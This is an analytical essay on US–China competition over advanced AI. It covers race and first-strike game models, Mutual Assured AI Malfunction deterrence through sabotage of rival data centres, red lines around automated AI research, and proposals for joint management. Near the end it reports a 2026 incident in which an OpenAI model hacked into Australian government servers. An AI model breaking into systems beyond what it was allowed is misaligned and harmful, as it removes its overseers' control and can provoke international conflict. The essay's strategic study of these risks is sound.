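**AI advisers.** The players in these models look many moves ahead, which Antony evidently failed to do. Advisers built on advanced AI could warn a government that it would be the next victim and help it organise a coalition in time. They could also draft counter-offers within minutes, which would make it harder for a threatened actor to buy off one attacker before the other responded. But they would weaken Deutsch and Singer's case for many poles, because AI systems could watch every rival closely at once, and the attention given to each would no longer fall as the number of poles grew.

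Three poles would be less independent than they looked if their governments all took advice from the same company's AI model. One flaw could mislead all three in the same way, and the company's own government might be able to influence the advice.

**Firms and states.** The number of players in an AI agreement depends on who can enforce it. If Washington can bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by law, those companies don't need to be patient or trust each other, and an agreement with China has two main players. The simple threshold is then 0.5. If Washington can't or won't bind them, the American side has three players, and the threshold rises to 0.75 even if China counts as one. More companies also means more data centres to inspect, however the players are counted.

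The models' focus on survival applies mainly to countries, because elimination means something different for companies. When one company buys another, the acquired company's staff and chips usually keep working, and customers may barely notice. The price-competition model fits companies better, but it was designed to explain cartels, which are illegal. Rival developers who agreed among themselves to slow down could be accused of forming a cartel, so they may need a government to approve the agreement or impose it.

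## Racing and the incentive to strike first between the United States and China

The United States and China could race to build superintelligence for years without fighting. They could also go to war over a lead that neither government planned, if American companies built it for profit and China feared what would come next. Two rivals have *strategic stability* when neither gains by starting an arms build-up and neither gains by striking first. The Cold War met only the second condition, as both superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads but neither launched a first strike.

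### The two-player race game

Suppose each government either races for superintelligence or holds back. If both hold back, each gets 0.6. Winning a race is worth 1 and losing it is worth 0. If anyone races, there is a probability r of a catastrophe, such as losing control of the AI, and a catastrophe gives both sides −C. A government that races alone wins unless catastrophe strikes, so it can expect (1 − r) − rC. This is better than 0.6 only if

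r < 0.4/(1 + C)

If C is 1, catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it, and the threshold is 0.2. The table gives the payoffs above and below this threshold, assuming that both are equally likely to win if both race.

| What the two sides do | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.6 each | 0.6 each |
| One races alone | 0.8 for the racer, −0.1 for the other | 0.4 for the racer, −0.3 for the other |
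| Both race | 0.35 each | 0.05 each |

When r is 0.1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. When r is 0.3, America does best to hold back if China holds back. But if China races, America does better to race too, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe either way and might at least win. The game is then a trust problem with two stable outcomes, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

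Beliefs about r therefore matter a great deal. A rise from 0.19 to 0.21 makes a race only slightly more dangerous, but it turns an agreement that both sides would break into one that each would keep as long as the other did. Both governments also have to believe that r is high enough. If America thinks r is 0.1 and China thinks it is 0.3, America will race, and then China will too.

Nobody can measure r in advance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers. At that level, racing alone is worthwhile unless C is above about 1.7.

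Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find the same division in a slightly different game. Two countries pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most kinds of work, at either a normal or an accelerated pace. A country that accelerates alone may still lose. If the lone racer in the game above won only 80 percent of the time, the threshold would fall from 0.2 to 0.11, so restraint is easier when racing alone is less likely to win.

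In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until someone develops AGI. Cooperation is easier in this version if developing at the normal pace earns more than racing until AGI arrives, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. The second condition looks less likely to hold than it did a year ago, now that some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

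The length of a race also matters because risk accumulates. If racing carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 10 percent after two years and 26 percent after six. With C at 1, a government that expects a short race is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that expects a long race has reason to cooperate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that adding cumulative risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

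### Safer technology and desperate followers

Partial progress on safety can make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose r, the chance of catastrophe if both sides race, is 0.25, and they trust each other enough to hold back. If researchers then reduce r to 0.15, racing becomes attractive again, both sides race, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 15 percent. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find this kind of *risk compensation* in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states that can either deploy a technology now or wait until they understand its dangers better. Safety research is still worth doing, because a large enough improvement outweighs the extra racing.

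Their model also includes a leader and a laggard. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close, the laggard cuts corners in the hope of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Roussel and colleagues find a similar case, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the laggard uses the pause to try to overtake it.

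It is unclear whether China is close enough to the United States to have reason to gamble. Its lag is short, but it has so much less compute that a gamble might have little chance of success. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests a bargain for unequal rivals, in which the laggard gives up the dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### The "suicide region"

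Many people assume that a terrible enough danger would stop a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't, once the race is under way. Let V be the value of being first to deploy AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and D the damage to each side if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

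follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage is the same whether a government leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deployment is worth its risks only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because a rational government in that range deploys even though it expects a net loss from doing so.

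If π is 0.8, I is 1 and D is 20, the suicide region runs from 1.25 to 6.25. Doubling D raises the upper end to 11.25 and leaves the lower end unchanged. A government that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. With these numbers, if it gives its own AI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent, it would deploy even if winning were worth nothing.

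The apparent contradiction between Tan's conclusion and that of Abraham and colleagues arises because Abraham and colleagues model the decision to start racing, while Tan models the decision to deploy when the rival is already racing. Similarly, in the race game above, neither r nor C affects America's choice once China is certain to race.

However, Tan compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy first. If waiting gives even a 25 percent chance that neither side deploys, and that outcome is worth 0, the lower end of the suicide region rises from 1.25 to 2.5. The lower end also now rises with D, so a worse catastrophe again deters deployment. The result therefore depends on a side that waits being nearly certain that its rival will deploy. Tan expects that inspections could reassure both sides while they are far from AGI, but could also trigger a final sprint when the laggard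 learns that the leader is about to finish.

Sharing the prize would help more, since neither side needs to be first if the follower gets half. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the follower 44 percent of the prize would be enough to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two sides combined. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) instead proposes a voluntary fund, financed from the race's gains, that would speed up safety research and so make deployment worthwhile sooner.

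### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about restraint. They accept two assumptions behind the case for an American race: that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that if both are true, racing is self-defeating.

A rival that saw America nearing such an advantage would have reason to attack first. America could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but then it would have no need to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America had no lead to give up for safety. Without good security, spies could steal the technology and America would gain little by racing.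 But good security would give its rivals more reason to use force, because they couldn't rely on theft.

Even if the United States won the race without a war, it would have to control an AI more powerful than any army. Katzke and Futerman think only extremely fast progress could create so large an advantage, and such speed would leave little time to develop ways to control the AI. If the United States did keep control, the few people in charge of the AI could dominate other Americans as easily as they could dominate foreigners, which would defeat the aim of protecting democracy.

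They conclude that the race is a trust problem and that verification doesn't have to be perfect. In the race game above, with C at 1 and r at 0.3, a government should hold back if it is at least 64 percent sure that its rival will too. In a more dangerous race, with r at 0.5, it needs to be only 29 percent sure, so an agreement can hold despite more doubt.

The argument works only against people who accept both assumptions. A government can pursue a strong AI industry and some military benefit without expecting to disarm anyone. Leaders who expect to control the AI themselves may also care little about the danger to democracy.

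Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could make the world safer, because a comfortable lead would let America slow down at the critical moment and then negotiate from strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that he assumes China wouldn't attack before America got that far, and that an American government would use its lead to work on safety.

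### Preventive war as a commitment problem

War is costly, so rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Among the reasons the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995 for why they sometimes fail are that each side has secrets about its strength and reasons to bluff, and that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how this inability to commit can cause war when power is shifting. The rising state would like to promise its rival generous treatment later, but once it is stronger it will want to break the promise. The declining state foresees this and may fight before its position worsens.

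Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 today and W in the future. The rising state would win a war today with probability p₁ and a later one with probability p₂, and war costs the declining state c. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p₁)(1 + W) − c. If it keeps the peace, the best possible offer is everything today, followed by a future share that reflects its weaker position, which gives it 1 + W(1 − p₂). Fighting is better if

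W(p₂ − p₁) > p₁ + c

With p₁ = 0.4, c = 0.1 and W = 5, the declining state does better by fighting if the rising state's chance of victory is about to increase by more than 10 percentage points. If that chance is about to go from 40 to 60 percent, the declining state expects 3.5 from war and at most 3 from peace.

The speed of a shift in power matters because a rising state can offset a slow shift with a series of small concessions, but no concession it can make today offsets a sudden shift. An AI lead that might last forever also makes W larger. If W were 20, a shift of 0.025 would be enough to create an incentive to strike first.

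Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises his work with Alexandre Debs, which makes preventive war look less likely. Most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth, so the rising state can choose whether to invest. If its rival can see the investment clearly, the rising state knows that investing would provoke an attack, so it doesn't invest. War therefore requires uncertainty about what the rising state is doing. This argument favours transparency, but it is hard to apply to AI. Satellite images can show a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it, and companies invest heavily in AI for commercial reasons even if their government has no military plan.

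The same commitment problem weakens Tan's idea of sharing the prize. A winner that could dominate everyone would have little reason to hand over the promised 44 percent, so the sharing would have to begin before anyone won.

### Nuclear arsenals and Taiwan

Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war. With p₁ = 0.4 and W = 5, no shift in power can justify a war that costs more than 2.6, which is less than half of everything at stake. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing, but think it more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Governments have taken such risks before. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three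 and an even chance of escalating to nuclear war.

An attacker might also hope to keep the fighting limited, for instance by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres. Suppose such a strike causes the attacker a loss of 0.1 and has a 5 percent chance of leading to a nuclear war that causes a further loss of 20. The expected loss is then 1.1. If the strike were as decisive as a full war, a shift of more than 0.3 would justify it. But it might only delay the rival's project, which makes it less attractive. This calculation does not address whether threats of such sabotage could themselves keep the peace.

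The more dangerous first strike in a crisis would be against nuclear forces. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that AGI won't make such a strike succeed, because the attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon in an operation it could never rehearse, while the defender could use decoys, move its missiles unpredictably and keep its command systems off the internet. This argument seems persuasive for AI that is somewhat better than today's, but less so for superintelligence, whose abilities are much harder to predict.

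Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders' beliefs matter more than what is technically possible. A government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent could still strike first. Rendall and colleagues add that a weakening state might delegate launch decisions to AI, much as the Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system to automate part of a retaliation. Automation might reassure a government that it could always retaliate, but it would also leave people less time to correct a false alarm.

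The United States and China could also go to war over Taiwan, which would probably stop most of the island's chip production and hurt both countries. But the more American chip controls keep Taiwan's best chips from China, the less China would lose if the factories closed, and the more it would gain by slowing America's AI expansion. This doesn't make an invasion likely, because China would still face enormous military and economic losses, but AI could make a decades-old dispute more dangerous.

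### Uncertain leads

Each government might overestimate its own position, because AI capability is much harder to count than missiles. A secret cyberattack could also leave a country weaker than its leaders realise when they enter a confrontation. Sarah Kreps therefore thinks the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is the problem, since competitors are already cutting corners. Kreps's proposal also depends on governments being open with each other, but a race gives them strong reasons for secrecy.

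Roussel and colleagues find that doubt about whether superintelligence is achievable makes restraint more attractive, because neither side can count on winning by racing. Doubt about who is ahead is more dangerous, since both sides may think they would win a war. Recent AI progress has probably reduced the first kind of doubt more than the second.

### Is either government racing for superintelligence?

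American politicians often talk as if they were in such a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance". But the same administration let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive military advantage. The slogans are equally consistent with a contest for markets and prestige.

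There is less evidence that China's government is racing. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that "US-associated actors" have created and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying that promotes this story comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes it. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, which a state trying to build a secret lead would probably forbid.

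The case that China isn't currently racing for superintelligence seems stronger than the case that it is, but there are reasons for doubt. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. China's small share of compute might reflect limits on how much it can buy rather than how much it wants. The government's public calm is only weak evidence, because a government that was racing would have good reason to hide it.

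How much this matters depends on r. In a prisoner's dilemma, America would race even if it knew that China was holding back. In the trust version, America would race if it falsely believed that China was racing, and China would then have to follow. Rendall and colleagues fear that American rhetoric will have this effect. But preventive war could occur even if neither government was racing. Leading American companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and if one of them seemed close, Chinese leaders would have to decide how to respond, whether or not Washington had asked the company to build it.

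## Deterrence by threatening a rival's AI projects

A government that fears a rival's AI project could try to disable it instead of going to war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this threat to lead to a standoff among the leading states, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a bipolar world has some protection against becoming unipolar, because each pole can hold the other back.

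### The argument in five steps

The case in *Superintelligence Strategy* runs roughly as follows.

1. A state with a large enough lead in AI could dominate its rivals, so the lead threatens their survival.
2. If that state loses control of its AI, this threatens their survival too.
3. Rivals can see a project of this size coming, and they can disrupt it.
4. They will therefore disrupt it before it succeeds.
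5. Every state can work this out in advance, so none of them makes the attempt.

The first two steps make it hard for the leader to reassure anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Better safety research wouldn't help much either, since a rival would still fear an AI that the leader fully controlled.

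The third step depends on how companies build AI today. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Disruption could range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. A state would start with mild measures and escalate only if its rival carried on, giving the rival several chances to stop.

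Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research. Attempting it is their clearest example of a bid for dominance, because it could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that *Superintelligence Strategy* mixes a forecast with a recommendation. The forecast is that states will behave this way, and the recommendation is that they should build a lasting arrangement on that behavior, for instance by agreeing on red lines and leaving their projects open to disruption. The forecast could be right even if the arrangement would be terrible, and a good arrangement might never come about.

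In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of the forecast, with America as the leader and China as the threatened state. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that America would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is about 25 percent.

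These are one researcher's guesses. The second is an awkward measure of deterrence because a fully successful threat never has to be carried out. Delaney does note that if America expected China to attack and itself to back down, its best choice might be not to race visibly.

The recommendation depends on values as well as probabilities. Delaney compares a MAIM regime that leads to a joint slowdown, one that escalates to nuclear war, and an American race that China doesn't resist. Suppose an American victory is worth 1 if the AI is safe and 0 if it isn't, and a race gives a 50 percent chance of safety. A slowdown raises this chance to 80 percent, but Americans value a safe future shared with China at 0.8, so the slowdown is worth 0.64. If nuclear war is worth 0, MAIM is better than racing if its chance of war is below 22 percent. If nuclear war is worth −1, the limit drops below 9 percent.

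Supporters of MAIM give some odd advice. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of security, so that rivals could see inside and rely on cyberattacks instead of missiles. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and a model that spies can steal may spread further. Laboratories would need security that stops criminals but not Chinese intelligence. That may be possible, since states are better at breaking in, but it leaves little room for error.

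### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation, so neither side has to use its weapons as long as the other doesn't strike. Under MAIM, a state has to act first, against a project that hasn't hurt anyone yet. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike.

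Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They compare it to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme and say it needs to hold only for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so the comparison is weak evidence about attacks on China or the United States.

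Because MAIM relies on pre-emption, an AI project that nobody can disrupt also undermines it, whereas submarines that nobody could find made the Cold War safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable.

Tan contrasts a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In a nuclear standoff, waiting is safe because each side can retaliate, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan assumes that the loser of a race to AGI can't retaliate, which makes waiting dangerous. MAIM might make waiting somewhat safer. With the numbers used earlier for Tan's model, a government that can't stop its rival deploys risky AI whenever winning is worth more than 1.25. If it has a 90 percent chance of stopping its rival,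 and stopping it leaves both with a payoff of 0, this threshold rises to 5.75. A government that trusts its ability to sabotage its rival therefore has less reason to hurry, but only if that trust is justified.

### Red lines and what rivals can observe

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: a state must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, its rival must be able to see it cross, and both must know where the line is.

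MIRI doubts that fully automated AI research can serve as a red line. That point comes very late in development, so the gap between ordinary AI-assisted programming and a decisive weapon could be small. A state can also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, as each new model does slightly more of the researchers' work. Even a state that wanted to avoid the line would find it hard, because any model that is much better at programming is probably also better at AI research.

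Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to find, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, but other states would have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

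Jason Ross Arnold discusses why a rival's AI progress is hard to observe in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). New algorithms are much harder to see than data centres, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Work is also spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Spying could also make matters worse, since an agent who monitors a rival's research can steal it.

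Arnold distinguishes two kinds of mistake. America might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was about to win, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing. False alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings. Suppose a rival is truly close to a decisive lead in 5 percent of years, analysts notice this 80 percent of the time, and they raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Only about 30 percent of their warnings would be correct.

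Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested the limit. Governments can clarify their limits through talks, and if that fails, they can use a mild first act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far. They also argue that the danger of misjudging a rival comes from superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM.

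This is a good answer to the complaint that the line is vague, but it would still be hard to tell when someone had crossed it. Everyone would know if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, whereas a fully automated research programme could look like a busy data centre from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race without MAIM would involve the same uncertainty, but governments could act on such uncertain evidence sooner if their doctrine were to prepare for it.

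MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are far easier to observe. But a line that early would also forbid a great deal of useful AI, and the United States and China have already built large data centres.

### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it and near-certainty that retaliation would succeed. They find that MAIM lacks most of them. A state could rebuild a damaged data centre or move its training elsewhere, and it might eventually hide its work or spread it over many sites. Mazarr, recalling an earlier critique written with two RAND colleagues, says neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons.

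Even successful sabotage may only cause delay. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected just 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. One essay describes war games on superintelligence in which America and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

An attacker also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. America could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

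Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI projects are vulnerable now and that protecting them would take time and money away from research. They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because a project can fail whether or not its owner finds the culprit. An unsigned reply below Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing a model could count as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals.

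The reply about attribution is correct if the aim is only to stop a project. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to work as a warning, and it can't if the target thinks a machine broke down or blames the wrong country. Open sabotage sends a clearer message than covert sabotage but is more likely to start a war. The doubts about effectiveness also remain, though they are weaker today because most frontier training happens in a few enormous data centres. They will get stronger if companies spread that training out.

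### A threat that costs no more than giving in

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state pursuing superintelligence would lose its project whether it gave in to the threat or was successfully sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Let V be the value of succeeding, s the probability that sabotage stops the project, and c whatever the victim loses beyond what it would have given up by stopping. Holding back is worth 0. Continuing is worthwhile if

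(1 − s)V > sc, which means s < V/(V + c)

If c is zero, any chance that its project will succeed is enough for the rival to proceed. If c is a tenth of V, sabotage has to work at least 91 percent of the time to deter the rival. If c equals V, 50 percent is enough. Sabotage can therefore deter if it is nearly certain to work or would cause much wider damage. MIRI expects that MAIM would have to rely on wider damage, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and considers this far more likely to escalate.

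Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The threat could push the rival away from especially dangerous methods and would force it to spend money on defences. If the rival ignored mild sabotage and refused to negotiate, other states would have better evidence of its intentions. They also doubt that any state would continue at all costs against such a response.

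That defends a weaker claim than step 5, since a state that proceeds more slowly and with stronger defences hasn't held back. But the RAND objection exaggerates how similar the losses from complying and from being sabotaged are. A government that gives up only fully automated research keeps its data centres and can still sell ordinary AI services, while a victim of sabotage might lose both. This makes c larger and the threat more effective. Unfortunately, the red line that requires a state to give up the least is also the one whose violation is hardest to detect. MIRI's earlier line on chips and computing power would be easier to enforce, but a state that obeyed it would lose nearly as much as one that was attacked.

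### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr thinks MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" instead, in which America and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would monitor the other's progress and keep investing, so that neither fell far behind. Most importantly, both would prepare to survive attacks and accidents by protecting data centres, spreading them out and strengthening essential services. A government that could always retaliate in some way would have less reason to panic about its rival's next model.

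Mazarr recognises that promises alone can't work when the two sides trust each other so little. The proposal relies mainly on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Scientific discoveries still need testing and factories take time to build, so no single breakthrough would let one country dominate. The main danger would be a series of separate emergencies, such as an engineered disease or an AI that escaped control, and bombing a rival's data centres wouldn't prevent them.

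Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Like Mazarr, they are inspired by how the Cold War rivalry became more stable.

Mazarr and Hendrycks give opposite advice about protecting data centres. If progress is gradual, protection removes the temptation to attack. If one country might suddenly pull ahead, its rivals could see protection as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before the work was finished. A government has to choose before it knows which forecast is right. It could reduce the risk by first protecting power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems, because this doesn't make a bid for AI dominance any safer from interference.

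### Two months or two years

Suppose automated research in one country makes AI a hundred times more capable. A rival's spies need a month to notice the first signs, its leaders need another month to agree on what they mean, and mild sabotage takes a third month to carry out and draw a response. The rival is also three months behind in its own research.

If the hundredfold gain takes two months, the leader completes it before the rival has attempted sabotage or begun its own automated research, and ends up at least a hundred times ahead. If the gain takes two years at a steady rate, the rival has 21 months left after its first sabotage attempt. The rival also makes the same progress three months behind the leader, so the leader finishes only about 1.8 times ahead (100^(3/24) ≈ 1.8). In this slower case, the leader can win a decisive advantage only if its progress speeds up sharply near the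 end or the rival loses its ability to follow.

| Step in the argument | Two months | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A lead threatens rivals' survival | Holds, though rivals may realise it too late | Holds only if rivals can't keep up |
| 2. Loss of control threatens them too | Holds, with almost no time for safety tests | Holds, with more time to prevent it |
| 3. Rivals can see and disrupt the project | They can disrupt it but probably won't see it in time | Holds at first, then weakens if the leader protects its project |
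| 4. Rivals will act | Doubtful, with little time to decide | Plausible for covert sabotage, doubtful for open attacks |
| 5. States hold back | Fails, unless an earlier red line stops them | Partly holds, most likely as a slowdown |

In the fast case, a three-month delay would let the rival catch up completely. But the rival would have only one chance and would have to act on poor evidence, and it might choose a large attack because there was no time to escalate gradually. In the slow case, three months is only an eighth of the total, so the rival would have to keep up its sabotage for years. It might prefer to put that effort into copying the leader.

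MAIM therefore works best when the transition happens at an intermediate speed. Delaney agrees, expecting that a transition lasting months to years would give China time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections fall in this range. Even so, a government can't tell at the first signs how long the transition will take. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a two-month transition, it may feel forced to act as though that were certain.

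The second step deserves more attention than it has received. A rival that is only slightly behind doesn't need to fear domination, but it could still be destroyed in a catastrophe caused by the leader's AI. In the two-year case, fear of a loss of control might therefore be the stronger reason for sabotage. Both governments can also admit to this fear, which makes it a better starting point for negotiated verification.

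### The thesis after the events of 2026

American planners have begun to discuss MAIM-like attacks openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by former White House official Jacob Stokes for the Washington think tank CNAS, considers how AGI could affect competition with China. According to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), Stokes wants the United States to prepare for drastic measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres, in case China is about to reach AGI first. Stokes also suggests that cyberattacks on AGI projects might not provoke large-scale retaliation, which is more optimistic than Wildeford and Delaney's reading of American nuclear policy.

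This is some support for step 4, since it shows that people close to government take sabotage seriously. But one think-tank report isn't government policy, and a threat can't deter China unless Chinese leaders believe Washington would carry it out. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, still thought policymakers were likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they had concrete evidence.

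METR's investigation of Anthropic provided some of that evidence in November. Anthropic cooperated with METR, but a foreign intelligence service would have to reach a similar judgement in secret, probably with worse data and less time. METR found a gradual acceleration, which fits Mazarr's forecast better than a sudden jump would, although it doesn't rule out a very fast final stage.

An incident in September showed how accidents could complicate deterrence. While Xi Jinping was visiting Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into government servers in Australia, an American ally (The Straits Times, *US v China*, 2026). If the servers had belonged to a Chinese AI laboratory, Beijing would have had to decide whether an American company had lost control of its model or Washington had begun a sabotage campaign. Hendrycks and Khoja's point that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution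 would be little help, because China might retaliate for an attack that nobody had ordered.

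## Joint US–China management of advanced AI

A direct line to Washington could help in a case like that, since Chinese officials could ask whether anyone had ordered the attack. But it wouldn't limit what either country builds. Some writers want the two governments to go much further and manage the most dangerous AI together in a *condominium*, an arrangement in which two powers jointly manage a domain and set rules for themselves and for third parties.

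Most condominiums have governed territory. Britain and France jointly ran the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu, from 1906 to 1980, with separate police forces. The closest precedent for a technology is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of it in August 1967. The final treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, while every other member promised not to acquire any.

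In a condominium, two governments write rules that all other countries have to live with. This differs from crisis communication, in which two governments talk but make no rules, and from ordinary arms control, whose rules bind only the countries that sign. The American–Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s, for example, left China free to build what it liked. A condominium also differs from a world body, which lets other countries help write the rules.

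### From a hotline to a joint project

| Arrangement | What the two governments would do | Whom it restricts | What they would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Warn each other about serious accidents | Nobody | Very little |
| Shared testing practice | Exchange methods for finding and reducing dangers | Nobody | Very little |
| Denial to non-state actors | Keep dangerous models from terrorists and criminals | Their own developers, and perhaps other countries' | Developers' security and safeguards |
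| Limits on training | Cap the size or type of training runs | Each other | Chips and what they compute |
| Jointly led treaty | Agree on limits and press everyone else to accept them | All countries | The same, worldwide |
| Joint project | Build the most advanced AI together | Each other, and anyone who might compete | The project itself, and any secret rival to it |

Only the treaty and the joint project are clearly condominiums. Denying models to non-state actors would become one if the United States and China also told developers in other countries what they may release.

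The industry analyst Paul Triolo proposes going beyond a hotline to a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and model theft. In their Brookings Institution article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) consider this too ambitious for now. They propose that government experts from both countries meet regularly to compare how they test models before release, starting with the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. These meetings would not involve trading concessions.

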